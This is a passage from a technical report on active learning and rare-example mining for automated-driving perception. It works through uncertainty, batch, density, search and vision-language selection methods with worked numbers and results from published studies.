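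In the classic stream setting, the model also updates after every selection, which is impractical for deep networks. *Stream-based Active Learning by Exploiting Temporal Properties in Perception* (Schmidt and Günnemann, 2023) therefore defines two intermediate settings. In "stream-batch", the model processes each drive once, may keep a limited number of its frames, and retrains before the next drive. In "pool-stream", every new drive goes into a pool, and all old frames remain available. Stream-batch is closer to what a vehicle with limited storage could do, although the vehicle would still have to store the candidate frames until the drive ends.

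### Uncertainty from one model

The simplest acquisition functions use the class probabilities p₁, p₂, … that a single network outputs for a sample. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, list three. Confidence sampling picks the samples whose highest probability is lowest. Margin sampling picks those with the smallest gap between the two highest probabilities,

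margin = p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎,

and entropy sampling those with the largest entropy,

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Entropy is 0 bits when the network puts all the probability on one class, and 1 bit when it splits it evenly between two.

The functions can rank the same objects differently. Suppose the network gives one object probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for pedestrian, cyclist and post, and another object 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Margin sampling selects the first object because its margin is 0, compared with 0.1 for the second. Entropy sampling selects the second because its entropy is 1.57 bits, compared with 1 bit for the first. Margin sampling is the better choice if the developer cares about confusion between two particular classes, while entropy also takes into account how probability is spread over the other classes.

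### Two models and two frames

A single network's probabilities do not show why it is uncertain, but comparing several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights can. Suppose two such networks process two frames, and each frame contains one object that may or may not be a pedestrian. Both networks output 50% for "pedestrian" on frame A, while on frame B one outputs 100% and the other 0%.

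The average prediction is 50% on both frames, so its entropy is 1 bit on both, and entropy sampling can't tell them apart. One remedy is the ensemble variance. With M models, where pₘ is model m's probability for a class and p̄ is the average,

variance = (1/M) Σ (pₘ − p̄)².

This is 0 for frame A and 0.25 for frame B. The other remedy is to subtract the average entropy of the individual models from the entropy of the average:

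I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ).

| Score | Frame A | Frame B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average prediction | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of the individual models | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Ensemble variance | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mutual information I | 0 bits | 1 bit |

I is the mutual information between the prediction and the model, or how much the true label would tell us about which model is right. The label for frame B would identify the right model with certainty, while the label for frame A would tell us nothing, because both models assigned the same probability to each answer.

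The table also gives a value for each of the two kinds of uncertainty introduced earlier. Aleatoric uncertainty, the ambiguity in the input, is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. Frame A might show a distant dark shape that covers only a few pixels, so an annotator would also have to guess what it is. Epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data can reduce, is the mutual information. Frame B might show a person carrying a mattress, whom one model recognises by the legs and the other misses because of the unusual outline. The two uncertainties add up to the entropy of the average prediction.

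Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) introduced this score as BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. They started from the expected drop in uncertainty about the model's parameters once the label arrives. This is infeasible to compute directly for a large network, but it equals the formula above, which needs only predictions. In practice, developers approximate the range of plausible models with a small ensemble or with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random parts switched off.

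BALD has two weaknesses that matter for corner cases. First, a label can be useful even when the models agree, because models trained on the same data share its gaps. Faced with a bear, every model in the ensemble may output "dog" with 95% confidence, which makes the mutual information close to zero. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) describes the second weakness, which is that BALD gives high scores to examples that reveal the model's parameters, whether or not they improve the predictions the user needs. A frame from a multi-storey car park may reveal a lot about the parameters but do little to improve predictions for a vehicle that stays on motorways.

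### Choosing a batch

All these scores rate samples one at a time, so the top-ranked samples can be nearly identical. Suppose the pool contains two nearly identical copies of frame B. Each has a BALD score of 1 bit, so the pair scores 2 bits. But the first label already shows which model is right, so labeling both provides only 1 bit of information.

*BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) computes the information of the whole batch jointly, which gives the correct value of 1 bit. Checking every possible batch is infeasible, so the algorithm adds one sample at a time, always the one that raises the joint score most. In a test on handwritten digits where each training image appeared three times with slightly different noise, ordinary BALD did worse than random selection, while BatchBALD still performed well. On the normal digit set, BatchBALD reached 95% accuracy with 200 labels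 and BALD with 250. Driving video, which also contains many near-identical images, resembles the first test more than the second.

Sener and Savarese ignore uncertainty and aim only for coverage. Their core-set method looks for the b new samples that minimise the largest distance from any sample to its nearest labelled one:

min over new samples S of  max over i  min over j in S ∪ L  d(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where L is the set already labelled and d is the distance in the network's embedding. This is the k-centre problem, and a greedy algorithm solves it approximately by repeatedly picking the sample furthest from everything labelled or picked so far. If the labelled image sits at 0 on a line and the unlabelled ones at 1, 2, 9 and 10, the algorithm picks 10 first and then 2, after which every image lies within 1 of a labelled one. Their theory also implies that a new label improves the guarantee only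 if it shrinks this largest distance.

Core-set selection is the general acquisition function closest to the data-based definition of a corner case. It uses an image's distance to the nearest labelled image, which the nearest-neighbour detector described earlier also measures when it is set to one neighbour. Like the detector, it depends on the embedding, and an image taken through a mud-covered lens can be as far from the labelled images as an image of a bear.

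BADGE, the method of Ash and colleagues, combines both aims. It treats the network's most likely class ŷ as the true label and computes the gradient of the loss for the last layer, which is the change that training on this label would make. The part of the gradient that belongs to class i is

gᵢ = (pᵢ − 1[i = ŷ]) · z(x),

where z(x) is the embedding and the bracket is 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. An uncertain sample has a long gradient. With two classes and the same embedding length, a 50/50 prediction gives a vector 50 times as long as a 99/1 prediction. The direction depends on what the sample looks like. BADGE then draws the batch at random, one sample at a time, with a probability proportional to the squared distance from the nearest sample already in the batch. Long vectors lie far from the rest, and so do vectors pointing in new directions, so the batch tends to be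 both uncertain and varied.

Ash and colleagues found that coverage often worked better in early rounds and uncertainty in later ones, and that BADGE usually matched the better of the two. But BADGE uses only one network. Either of the two models would produce a long gradient on frame A and a gradient of zero on frame B, so BADGE would favour frame A, even though a model would learn nothing from its label.

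### What object detection adds

Most of this work concerns classifiers, which give one answer per image. A detector may output fifty boxes for a street scene, and the algorithm has to combine their scores into one score for the frame. Suppose one frame shows 40 parked cars with an entropy of 0.1 bits each, and another shows a single strange object with 1 bit. Adding up the scores ranks the parked cars higher, 4 bits to 1, while taking the maximum or the mean ranks the strange object higher. But with the mean, nine parked cars next to the strange object would lower that frame's score from 1 bit to 0.19. The maximum avoids this, but a single false detection can then determine a frame's rank. None of these rules gives any score to an object without a box, a problem that density-based mining of rare examples, covered in the next section, tries to address.

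A detection's position can also be wrong. Two models may both label an object "pedestrian" while one draws its box around only the person and the other includes the pushchair. An ensemble can measure this disagreement as the spread of the box coordinates, but that spread is in pixels and class uncertainty is in bits, so combining them requires choosing how to weight each one.

Video makes the duplicate problem worse. At ten frames per second, a car waiting at a red light for a minute records 600 almost identical frames, and if one scores high, the others do too.

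Researchers usually set the labelling budget in frames, but annotators draw boxes, so a crowded junction takes longer to label than an empty road. Sharma and colleagues counted the boxes in equal numbers of images and found that an earlier method, PPAL, had used 18.6% more boxes than their own on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and 22.8% more on the smaller PASCAL VOC. Adding up object scores pushes a method towards frames with many boxes. For video, the budget can also be set in tracks, each of which follows one object through many frames. Annotation software can fill in the boxes between a few hand-drawn ones, so the tenth frame of a track takes much less work than a first frame from somewhere new. A budget in tracks would favour short clips over scattered single frames. The five methods below all count frames.

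### Selecting frames on the vehicle

Temporal Predicted Loss, the 2023 method of Schmidt and Günnemann, uses the order of the frames to avoid selecting duplicates. A small add-on to the network learns to predict the network's loss on each frame, which gives a measure of uncertainty that takes little compute. The method then ranks frames by how fast the predicted loss changes over time rather than by how high it is. If the predicted loss over five frames is 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, ordinary uncertainty sampling would select the last three frames, while Temporal Predicted Loss would select only the third.

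The study tested its method mainly on a simple task, deciding whether an image shows a city, a motorway, a country road or, depending on the dataset, a construction site or gravel road. One dataset came from real drives in southern Germany and the other from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. On the game data, the method used with one network matched the accuracy of full training with about 21.3% of the data, while the other stream methods needed 23% to 23.8%. Selection took 4.6 seconds, compared with 33 for core-set and 835 for BatchBALD. On pixel labelling, the method had the highest mIoU of those compared, but none reached the level of full training. The study left object detection to future work.

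FrameScope, by Zhu and Yoon (2025), in *FRAMESCOPE*, does work with a detector. The vehicle scores its own video, sends the best 10% of frames to a larger model in the cloud for labelling, and retrains its small detector on board. The score of a frame x has two parts:

score(x) = −T(x) − d(x).

T(x) comes from windows of five consecutive frames. For each pair of frames in a window, the method computes how similarly they would change the network in training. It collects the results in a matrix and takes the trace of its inverse. For two frames with gradients of length 1 and a similarity of c, the trace is 2 / (1 − c²), which is 2 if c is 0 and about 100 if c is 0.99. Repetitive video therefore has a high trace and scores low. Frames near the middle of a window count for more. Zhu and Yoon also describe a weight that favours frames where the scene is changing quickly, such as during a sharp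 turn. In the published formulas, however, this weight appears as the same factor in the numerator and the denominator and cancels out, so either their software differs from the formulas or the weight has no effect.

The other part, d(x), is the distance between the frame and sample images from the new surroundings. FrameScope subtracts this distance, so it prefers frames typical of the new surroundings. This suits a car that has moved to a new city but hinders a search for corner cases.

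For the test, Zhu and Yoon trained the detector on Waymo's public data, then showed it 180 BDD100K videos in six phases of about 6,000 frames, ordered roughly from easy to hard. They ordered the videos in three ways and measured the AP for cars at the end.

| Videos ordered by | FrameScope | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Type of place | 52.9% | 50.4% (frames where objects appear or vanish) |
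| Time of day | 49.4% | 47.2% (random frames) |
| Weather | 51.9% | 50.9% (frames where objects appear or vanish) |

The vehicle uploaded 1.5 GB per phase instead of 15.5 GB. Training on every frame would have given 55.2% in the time-of-day test, nearly six points more than training on the selected frames. The results cover only cars, the most common class. Because the cloud model supplies the labels, the vehicle can't learn to recognize an object that the cloud model can't recognize.

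### Three detection methods from 2026

Nearly all the scores so far come from the model being trained, so they miss errors that the model makes with confidence. *Generative Verification* (Zhang and Gong, 2026) uses a second model to check the detector. The method crops the image to each predicted box and gives the crop to a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an output step by step. Here, the output is a class label instead of a picture. The diffusion model isn't given the detector's confidence. It generates ten labels, and the method counts how many match the detector's label. Detections with no matches rank highest, with the most confident ones first, and detections with ten matches rank lowest. A badly placed box also tends to get few matches, because the crop doesn't show the object properly, so the method doesn't need to weight class errors against position errors.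 A frame's score is the sum over its most confident detections, up to three.

On COCO, the detector reached an AP of 30.3% after one round and 31.5% after two, each time about one point ahead of the best earlier method. But Zhang and Gong took most of the competing results from other papers, and their own detector was already 0.27 points ahead before any selection. On VOC 2007, the lead was 0.17 points after one round and 0.02 after two. The checking model also starts with an image encoder trained on millions of other photographs, and Zhang and Gong did not test how much of the gain comes from that.

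In a companion paper, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Distance to Class Prototypes*, try to get more out of a single detector. They add a term to the training loss that pulls the embeddings of objects of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. The method then stores up to 1,000 embeddings of confidently detected objects from the labelled images as reference points. A new detection with embedding P, predicted class c and confidence q gets the score

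u = (1 − max over i of cos(P, Aᵢ)) · q,

where the Aᵢ are the reference points of class c. A detection with 80% confidence scores 0.08 if its best match has a cosine similarity of 0.9, and 0.56 if the best match is only 0.3. The method looks for the nearest reference point instead of the class average because a class forms several clusters. Wine bottles and champagne bottles, for instance, lie apart, and their average may resemble neither.

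The score beat entropy sampling by 0.9 and 1.1 points on VOC in the two rounds, and by 0.1 and 0.6 on COCO. It needs one pass through the network per image, while Monte Carlo dropout needs 25 to 50. Zhang and Gong describe three weaknesses. The score ignores badly placed boxes, and it averages over three detections, which dilutes a single odd one. It is also low for an unknown object that lands near a known class, so it would again miss the bear that looks like a dog.

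Both papers use the same detector, image counts and test set on COCO, yet their results for random selection differ by 0.5 to 0.6 points. That difference is as large as some of the gains they report, which is one reason this report covers the comparison with random labelling in a separate section. Neither paper used driving data.

Sharma and colleagues did. Their method, Portable Active Learning, needs only a detector's outputs, so a developer can add it without changing the detector or its training. Detectors usually propose many overlapping boxes for an object and then delete all but the best one. For each class, the method fits a simple logistic model that estimates from two numbers, the count of overlapping proposals x₁ and the confidence x₂, whether a detection is real:

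P(real) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂))).

Each object's score is the entropy of this probability, so detections with a probability near 0.5 rank highest. The object score makes up 90% of the frame's score. The rest is higher for frames with several rare classes or high overall uncertainty, and lower for frames similar to ones already ranked higher.

The method also splits the budget between classes, giving each a share proportional to 1 minus its average frequency among the labelled objects and the new detections. With BDD100K's ten classes, a class that makes up 60% of the objects gets 4.4% of the budget, and one that makes up 1% gets 11%.

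With 12.5% of BDD100K labelled, a mid-sized detector reached a mean AP of 46.7%, compared with 45.5% with PPAL and 44.8% with entropy sampling. A much smaller detector, of the kind that fits in a car, reached 13.3%, compared with 12.2% with entropy sampling. The gains were similar on VOC (0.9 points) and COCO (1.4 points). These figures are averages over all classes, so they don't show how much the rare classes gained.

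A weakness of the class budget is that its formula caps each class at the number of detections of that class in the unlabelled pool. If the detector misses every train in those images, trains get a budget of zero, even if the cameras recorded many.

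## How can rare cases be told from hard ones, and found when the model misses them?

A detector can be uncertain about common objects as well as rare ones. A parked car 80 metres away that reflects only a dozen lidar points can make it as uncertain as a type of vehicle absent from its training data. Labelling another such car adds little, because the lidar points don't contain enough information to identify it. Developers looking for corner cases therefore need a score that separates a lack of training data from a lack of information in the input. They also need a way to find objects the detector misses, which receive no score.

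### Measuring rareness

In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) at Waymo distinguished rare objects from hard ones. They call an object rare if the model's uncertainty about it is epistemic, and hard if the uncertainty is aleatoric, usually because the object is far away or partly hidden. They focused mainly on variety within a class. A dataset can contain plenty of vehicles but hardly any flatbed trailers, and counting labels per class won't reveal the shortage.

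Their first method estimates rareness directly. A lidar detector trained on the labelled data runs over all the recordings, labelled and unlabelled. For every box it predicts, the method takes the matching patch of the detector's internal bird's-eye map of the scene and condenses it into one embedding. A second network, a normalising flow, estimates how densely the embeddings lie around that of each object.

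A normalising flow is an invertible function that a network learns from data. It maps an embedding x to a point z, and training shapes it until the points z follow a standard bell curve, whose density is easy to compute. The density of x then follows from

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|,

where the last term corrects for how much the function stretches the space around x. The rareness of object i is

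rᵢ = −log p(xᵢ).

Suppose the embedding were a single number, the vehicle's length, and that lengths followed a bell curve with a mean of 5 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The flow would learn z = (x − 5) / 0.5, which stretches the scale by a factor of 2. A 5-metre car would then have a rareness of 0.2 and a 7-metre van one of 8.2. Real flows do this in many dimensions and can fit several clusters of different shapes.

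Earlier attempts to detect unfamiliar images with flows on raw pixels had failed. The flows sometimes gave unfamiliar images a higher probability than familiar ones, apparently because they captured local pixel patterns rather than content. On embeddings, the flow gave lower densities, as hoped, to large vehicles, to vehicles from a mostly rainy region outside the main dataset, and to pedestrians, which it had never trained on. The detector's recall was also strongly correlated with the density, so the detector tended to miss the objects that the flow rated as rare.

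The flow learns from both pools, so it measures what is rare in all the recordings, whereas the data-based definition refers to what is rare in the training data. In Waymo's experiment, the labelled set was a random sample of the recordings, so the two kinds of rarity hardly differed. They would differ if a fleet moved to a city full of trams. After a few weeks, trams would be common in the recordings and get low rarity scores, even if nobody had labelled one.

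### Uncertainty with a filter

The second method starts from the ensemble variance of the previous section and throws out the hard objects. Each of five detectors gives object i a confidence sᵢ, which is 0 if the detector misses the object, and vᵢ is the variance of the five values. The filter is

hᵢ = 1 if the object has more than 200 lidar points and is less than 50 m away, otherwise 0,

and the score is rᵢ = hᵢ · vᵢ. Suppose the five confidences are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0. The variance is 0.14, so the object scores 0.14 at a distance of 30 m with 500 points, and 0 at a distance of 70 m.

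Jiang and colleagues select whole tracks, so their 50 m filter can still keep distant views of rare objects. Those views matter because a car at 120 km/h covers 50 m in a second and a half, and its detector has to recognise an overturned lorry from much farther away. If the car gets within 50 m of the lorry at any time, one good detection is enough to select the track, and the annotator then labels the lorry in the distant frames too. The filter does lose rare objects that never come close, such as something odd on the far side of a wide junction.

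Labelling by track also takes less work than labelling by frame. Starting with the rarest detection, an annotator checks that the object exists and labels its track. The software then deletes all other detections that overlap with the track, so the same trailer isn't labelled twice. This continues down the ranking until the budget runs out. A model then labels the remaining objects in the selected frames, because a detector trained on frames with unlabelled ordinary cars would learn to ignore them. The budget counts only labelled tracks. It excludes the time annotators spend rejecting false detections, which may well have unusual embeddings and so rank as rare.

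### What Waymo's methods found

Jiang and colleagues tested both methods on vehicles in the Waymo Open Dataset, which has 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each. They kept the labels for a random 10% of the training recordings and hid the rest. Each method then selected 1,268 tracks, about 3% of those with hidden labels. The known rare group was vehicles over 7 m long, which make up just under 4% of all vehicles.

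| Choice of tracks | Share of vehicles over 7 m | AP, vehicles over 7 m | AP, all vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra tracks | – | 37.8% | 84.5% |
| Random | 2.60% | 35.5% | 87.3% |
| Ensemble variance | 13.72% | 35.3% | 86.9% |
| Ensemble variance with filter | 24.61% | 47.8% | 88.6% |
| Density | 30.60% | 48.3% | 88.2% |
| Largest predicted boxes | – | 49.8% | 86.5% |
| "Oracle hard" | – | 34.1% | 86.5% |
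| "Oracle size" | 100% | 58.3% | 86.9% |
| Labels for all recordings | – | 60.2% | 89.5% |

The two "oracle" rows use the hidden labels, so developers couldn't use these methods in practice. "Oracle hard" selects the tracks on which the detector was wrong or unsure, and it did worse on large vehicles than random selection. This is strong evidence that rare cases differ from hard ones, because even perfect knowledge of the model's errors led to labels that didn't help.

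Going by the shares in the table, the plain ensemble found about 174 large vehicles, compared with 33 for random selection, but the AP on large vehicles was no better. Many of the 174 were presumably far away or hidden. Adding the filter raised the number to about 312 and the AP by 12.5 points. The flow's density estimates raised the number to about 388 but the AP by only another half point. The filter therefore did nearly as well as the flow, and it takes little computation itself, although it needs five detectors.

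Three of the methods left the detector worse on large vehicles than it had been with no extra tracks, and the cause seems to be the automatic labels. In these runs the detector labelled the remaining objects itself. When it did this without any mined tracks, its AP on large vehicles fell from 37.8% to 35.0%, probably because it was training on its own mistakes. Better automatic labels from a stronger offline model raised AP to 41.9% without mining. Combining these labels with density and the filter raised it to 57.1%, and doubling the budget raised it to 61.2%, slightly above the result with every recording labelled.

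Size is only a stand-in for rarity. A city bus is longer than 7 m but hardly a corner case, while a small home-made trailer may be one. The table shows the problem, because choosing the largest predicted boxes beat density on large vehicles by 1.5 points, though it did less for vehicles overall. The experiment shows that density finds one known rare group without information about size, but it doesn't measure how well the method finds groups nobody has defined.

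Jiang and colleagues also ranked the dataset's own labelled objects by density. The rarest objects included a motorcycle underneath a trailer, truck loading ramps, protruding ducts and irregular flatbeds, but also a small number of labelling errors. Such errors are expected because a box around the wrong thing has an unusual embedding. The ranking is therefore useful for cleaning up a dataset, and the errors are another reason to have a second annotator check rare finds.

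### Objects without a box

Density can flag an odd vehicle even when the detector labels it a car with 95% confidence, but only if some detector has proposed a box around it. Without a box, there is no patch to cut out, embed and score. An ensemble helps a little. If one detector in five finds an object with 90% confidence and the others miss it, the variance is 0.13, nearly as high as in the earlier example. If all five miss it, the procedure misses it too, and detectors trained on the same data miss many of the same objects. A developer could keep boxes of very low confidence, but annotators would then have more false detections to reject.

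The general problem is older than automated driving research. *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (Attenberg and Provost, 2009) studied classifiers that keep advertisements off web pages with content such as hate speech. Depending on the category, between one page in ten thousand and one in ten million belongs to the rare class. A selection method that doesn't already solve the classification problem will mostly pick ordinary pages. The model then learns from those pages and makes the same picks again. In the most extreme cases, active learning found no examples of the rare class.

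The arithmetic for driving is similar. If one frame in 10,000 shows a horse-drawn carriage, a random starting set of 1,750 frames has about a 16% chance of containing one. Until the set includes a carriage, the classifier has no class for carriages, so its uncertainty scores can't reflect doubt about whether an object is a carriage.

In *Why label when you can search?* (2010), Attenberg and Provost propose having people search for examples of each class with whatever tools they have, instead of labelling what an algorithm picks. On six text collections, with between 20 and 200 ordinary items for each rare one, search improved the classifiers much faster than active learning did. However, they simulated the search by drawing rare items at random from a labelled pool. Real searchers find what they think of looking for, so their examples would be less varied, and the simulation probably overstates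 the benefit of searching. Attenberg and Provost also note that keyword filters bias the training data towards particular kinds of the rare class. In the company where they ran their system, combining searching and labelling worked better than either alone.

Searching for a rare object is worthwhile when it takes less time than finding one by labelling selected frames. If labelling a frame takes a minute and one selected frame in 10,000 shows a carriage, finding each carriage takes 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours, and almost any search is faster. Once the detector recognises carriages well enough for one selected frame in ten to show one, labelling finds a carriage every ten minutes, and a search that takes half an hour to find one is no longer worthwhile.

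Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* that adding search can exponentially reduce the number of labels needed on some problems. For example, suppose the rare class occupies a single stretch covering one ten-thousandth of a line. A learner that can only ask for labels needs on the order of 10,000 of them to hit the stretch once. After a searcher supplies one point inside it, the learner can use repeated halving to locate each end to within a millionth of the line's length, with 20 labels per end. Street scenes don't lie on a line, but there too the first example of a rare class seems to take by far the most labels to find.

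### Searching with a few examples

Once a developer has a few examples, perhaps from an incident report, software can search for more. *TALISMAN* (Kothawade, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) starts from two to five images in which someone has marked the target, such as a motorcycle at night. BDD100K contains fewer than one motorcycle at night for every thousand cars.

The method compares each example image q with each unlabelled image u. It takes the embeddings of the marked objects in q and of all the regions that the detector proposes in u, computes the cosine similarity of every pair, and keeps the highest value as S(q, u). One good match in a busy street is therefore enough, whatever else the image contains. It then looks for the batch A that maximises

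I(A; Q) = Σ over q in Q of max S(q, a) + Σ over a in A of max S(q, a).

The first sum takes the maximum over the images a in the batch, so the sum is high if every example has a good match. The second takes the maximum over the examples q, so it is high if every selected image resembles some example.

The method might have to pick two of three candidates using two examples, a motorcycle seen from the front and one seen from the side. The first two candidates are near-duplicates, with similarities of 0.90 and 0.88 to the front view and 0.2 to the side view. The third has a similarity of 0.1 to the front view and 0.7 to the side view. The method picks the first and third candidates, one of each view, because together they score 3.2, while the near-duplicates score 2.88. A simpler variant in the same paper adds up all the similarities and would pick the near-duplicates.

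On rare groups in BDD100K and the PASCAL VOC photographs, Kothawade and colleagues report an AP about 5% to 14% above that of other active learning methods. They built the starting sets to make the chosen groups rare, and they already knew which groups they would test. The method also uses the detector's own region proposals and embeddings, so it partly has the same blind spot. Region proposals come from an early stage that marks where something might be before the detector classifies it, so an object can have a proposal even if the detector goes on to miss it. But a detector that has learned little about motorcycles may also give them poor embeddings, and an early detector trained on 5% of BDD100K reached about 9% AP on motorcycles, compared with 55% on cars.

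### Searching by description

Vision-language models, which are trained on huge numbers of images with accompanying text, don't depend on the detector. They can embed a typed phrase and a camera image in the same space, so a developer can search recordings for "person on crutches" without an example image.

*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026), from Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University, measured how well this works on driving data. It combined 423,798 images from 11 public datasets. Annotators spent eight months checking every image for 90 rare classes, including rollators, wheelbarrows, harvesters and animal statues, and averaged more than a minute per image. Earlier collections of rare objects used software to preselect the scenes, which makes rare things look more common than they are and leaves out whatever the software missed. In SearchAD, each of the 30 rarest classes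 appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images.

A search program ranks all the test images for each class. The main score is again average precision, but calculated from the ranking instead of from boxes. For each relevant image, it takes the share of images up to that rank that are relevant, and the score is the average of these shares. If two images show a rollator and the search ranks them 1st and 10th, the score is (1/1 + 2/10) / 2, or 60%.

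The best method, NARADIO, reached a mean of 14.27% when searching by text. The best result for searching by example, with five pictures per class, was 8.31%. Embacher and colleagues attribute NARADIO's lead to its use of high-resolution images and to comparing the query with small patches of the image instead of one summary of the whole. Both matter because the targets are tiny, with a median box smaller than 28 by 28 pixels in the category that includes hydrants and shopping trolleys. Even so, NARADIO reached only 4.12% on traffic signs, against 17.20% on unusual vehicles.

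Its search for medical staff wrongly returned ambulances, its search for open bonnets returned cars with other parts open, and its search for fog returned dirty windscreens. Another model, BLIP2, improved somewhat in text search, from 9.14% to 12.06%, after Embacher and colleagues trained it on the new labels.

These low scores are less of a problem for collecting training data than for measuring how often something occurs. If K images are relevant, about 18% of NARADIO's first K results are correct on average. An annotator would look at five or six images per find, compared with about 1,400 random ones for a class that appears in 250 of 344,966 images. The average covers all 90 classes, and the rarest may well do worse. The other 82% of the relevant images are further down the ranking, where nobody is likely to look.

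### Rare words instead of queries

Text search requires somebody to think of the query, and better models won't change that. *VLMine* (Ye, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), developed mostly at the robotaxi company Cruise, needs no query. It uses a vision-language model to describe the unusual road users in each camera image. A language model condenses the description into keywords, and the method counts how often each keyword occurs in the whole collection. It then ranks images by the count of their rarest keyword, lowest first. An image that yields "car" (30,000 occurrences), "bus" (900) and "cement mixer" (12) is therefore ranked by the 12. Averaging the three counts would give about 10,300 and hide the cement mixer's rarity. Counting also measures rarity within the fleet's own recordings, which matters because a vehicle that is unusual on the internet may be common in the city where the fleet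 drives.

Ye and colleagues also combined this ranking with the disagreement of five detectors. The two scores have different units, so the method selects every frame that no other frame beats, rather than weighting the scores. One frame beats another if it is at least as high on both scores and higher on at least one. The method then removes these frames from the pool and repeats until the budget is full. In a test on ordinary photographs, this worked better than averaging the scores.

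On the Waymo dataset, with the same split as Jiang and colleagues, the AP came out as follows.

| Objects | Detector disagreement | Rare keywords | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |
| Vehicles of 8 m or more | 27.1% | 38.0% | 39.3% |
| Vehicles of 10 m or more | 16.7% | 25.2% | 25.1% |
| All pedestrians | 66.4% | 65.2% | 65.4% |
| Pedestrians up to 1.4 m tall | 15.2% | 18.7% | 21.6% |
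| Pedestrians up to 1.2 m tall | 10.4% | 9.6% | 11.6% |

The gains on long vehicles are large, but the baseline may be weak. Ye and colleagues name the baseline after Waymo's density method but describe it as ensemble disagreement. In Waymo's test, disagreement without the filter was no better than random selection on large vehicles, and the keyword study reports no results for random selection on driving data. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain a developer would still get over the density method.

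The examples they give show more about how the two signals differ. Disagreement tended to pick out large vehicles, as well as common ones in difficult views. The keywords picked out unusual vehicles of normal size, such as a small dump truck or a detached trailer. The language side wrongly flagged a badly parked van, missed the fire engine in the same scene, and mistook a yellow wall for a yellow truck.

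The model also often described a dog that wasn't there when shown a busy city street. Ye and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because a recurring error makes its keyword common and so lowers the rank of the frames concerned. But frames with real dogs share that keyword, so they would be ranked lower too. In the driving test, the language model also discarded keywords unrelated to vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists. That suits a test on those classes, but a fleet operator looking for bears or lost mattresses would have to change this step.

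Tsujimoto (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection*, applied language to single objects instead of whole frames. The method has four steps:

1. A ready-made image detector, YOLOv8, crops the objects out of more than 40,000 nuScenes images.
2. Two outlier tests on the embeddings pick about 10,000 unusual crops.
3. A vision-language model writes a caption for each crop.
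4. The software matches the captions to a list of concepts and selects the scenes that contain the target concepts.

One of the outlier tests repeatedly splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to isolate an object. The other reduces the embeddings to two dimensions and measures the distance to the nearest neighbours. A developer can read the caption to see why a scene was selected, but can't learn this from a density or a variance.

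Tsujimoto trained a lidar detector on a random 10% of the data plus 10% selected for bicycles and motorcycles. Compared with a random 20%, the AP rose from 31.1% to 34.6% for motorcycles and from 7.5% to 11.2% for bicycles. Training on all the data gave 55.3% and 37.4%, so the selection closed only a small part of the gap. Targeting clearly didn't help with construction vehicles. Their AP was 8.5% when Tsujimoto targeted them together with bicycles, 8.8% with random selection, 9.3% when the targets were bicycles and motorcycles, and 9.4% with a general search for rare objects. These differences are small enough to be chance. Tsujimoto's plausible explanation is that excavators, bulldozers and cement mixers look very different from one another, and the language model confuses many of them with ordinary trucks.

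The first step also reintroduces a blind spot, because objects that YOLOv8 fails to crop never get captions. YOLOv8 is a different model and works on camera images, so its misses should differ from those of the lidar detector, but the method is less independent than one that describes the whole frame. Tsujimoto left the comparison with active learning to future work.

### Unfamiliar but useless

Every method that searches for unfamiliar data also finds data that isn't useful. For example, if a test vehicle's cameras keep recording on a farm track or in a private yard, they will capture many frames unlike anything in the training set, but labelling those frames won't improve a system designed for motorways.

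Schmidt, Schenk and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Filtering and Data Discovery Active Learning*, try to drop data outside the system's task and keep new classes. In their driving example, a horse-drawn carriage is a new class worth learning, while off-road scenes and private property are outside the task. Their method, Joda, sorts the unlabelled pool with the network it is training, so it needs no second model.

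It relies on the annotators' rejects. When the selection includes an irrelevant image, the annotator marks it as such, and the image stays in the training set with a special role. The loss is

L = L_CE + λ · L_OE.

L_CE is the usual classification loss on relevant images. L_OE applies to the rejects and is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability, and λ, set to 0.5, balances the two. After training, Joda computes an energy for each unlabelled image from the network's raw class scores fᵢ:

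E(x) = −log Σ exp(fᵢ(x)).

An image with scores of 6, 0 and 0 has an energy of −6.0, and one with three scores of 0 has −1.1. Images above a threshold drop out. Joda sets the threshold on the labelled images, at the point where the share of rejects it catches exceeds the share of relevant images it wrongly discards by the widest margin. (The loss rewards equal scores and not low ones, so three scores of 6 would satisfy it and still pass the filter. In the tests, the separation worked anyway.)

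Each remaining image gets a score that combines its energy with its distance in the embedding from its predicted class, divided by its distance from the other classes. The better the network separates the known classes, the more weight this ratio gets. A correction favours classes with few labels. A new class joins training only after annotators find a set number of examples of it.

New classes pass the filter because the network is trained to give flat outputs only for rejects. An image of a carriage should still produce fairly high scores for something like "car" or "truck". This assumes that useful new objects resemble the known classes more than useless ones do, which is true of a carriage but may not be true of a fallen tree or a roll of carpet on the road. Discarding an image of one of those would do more harm than wasting a few hundred labels.

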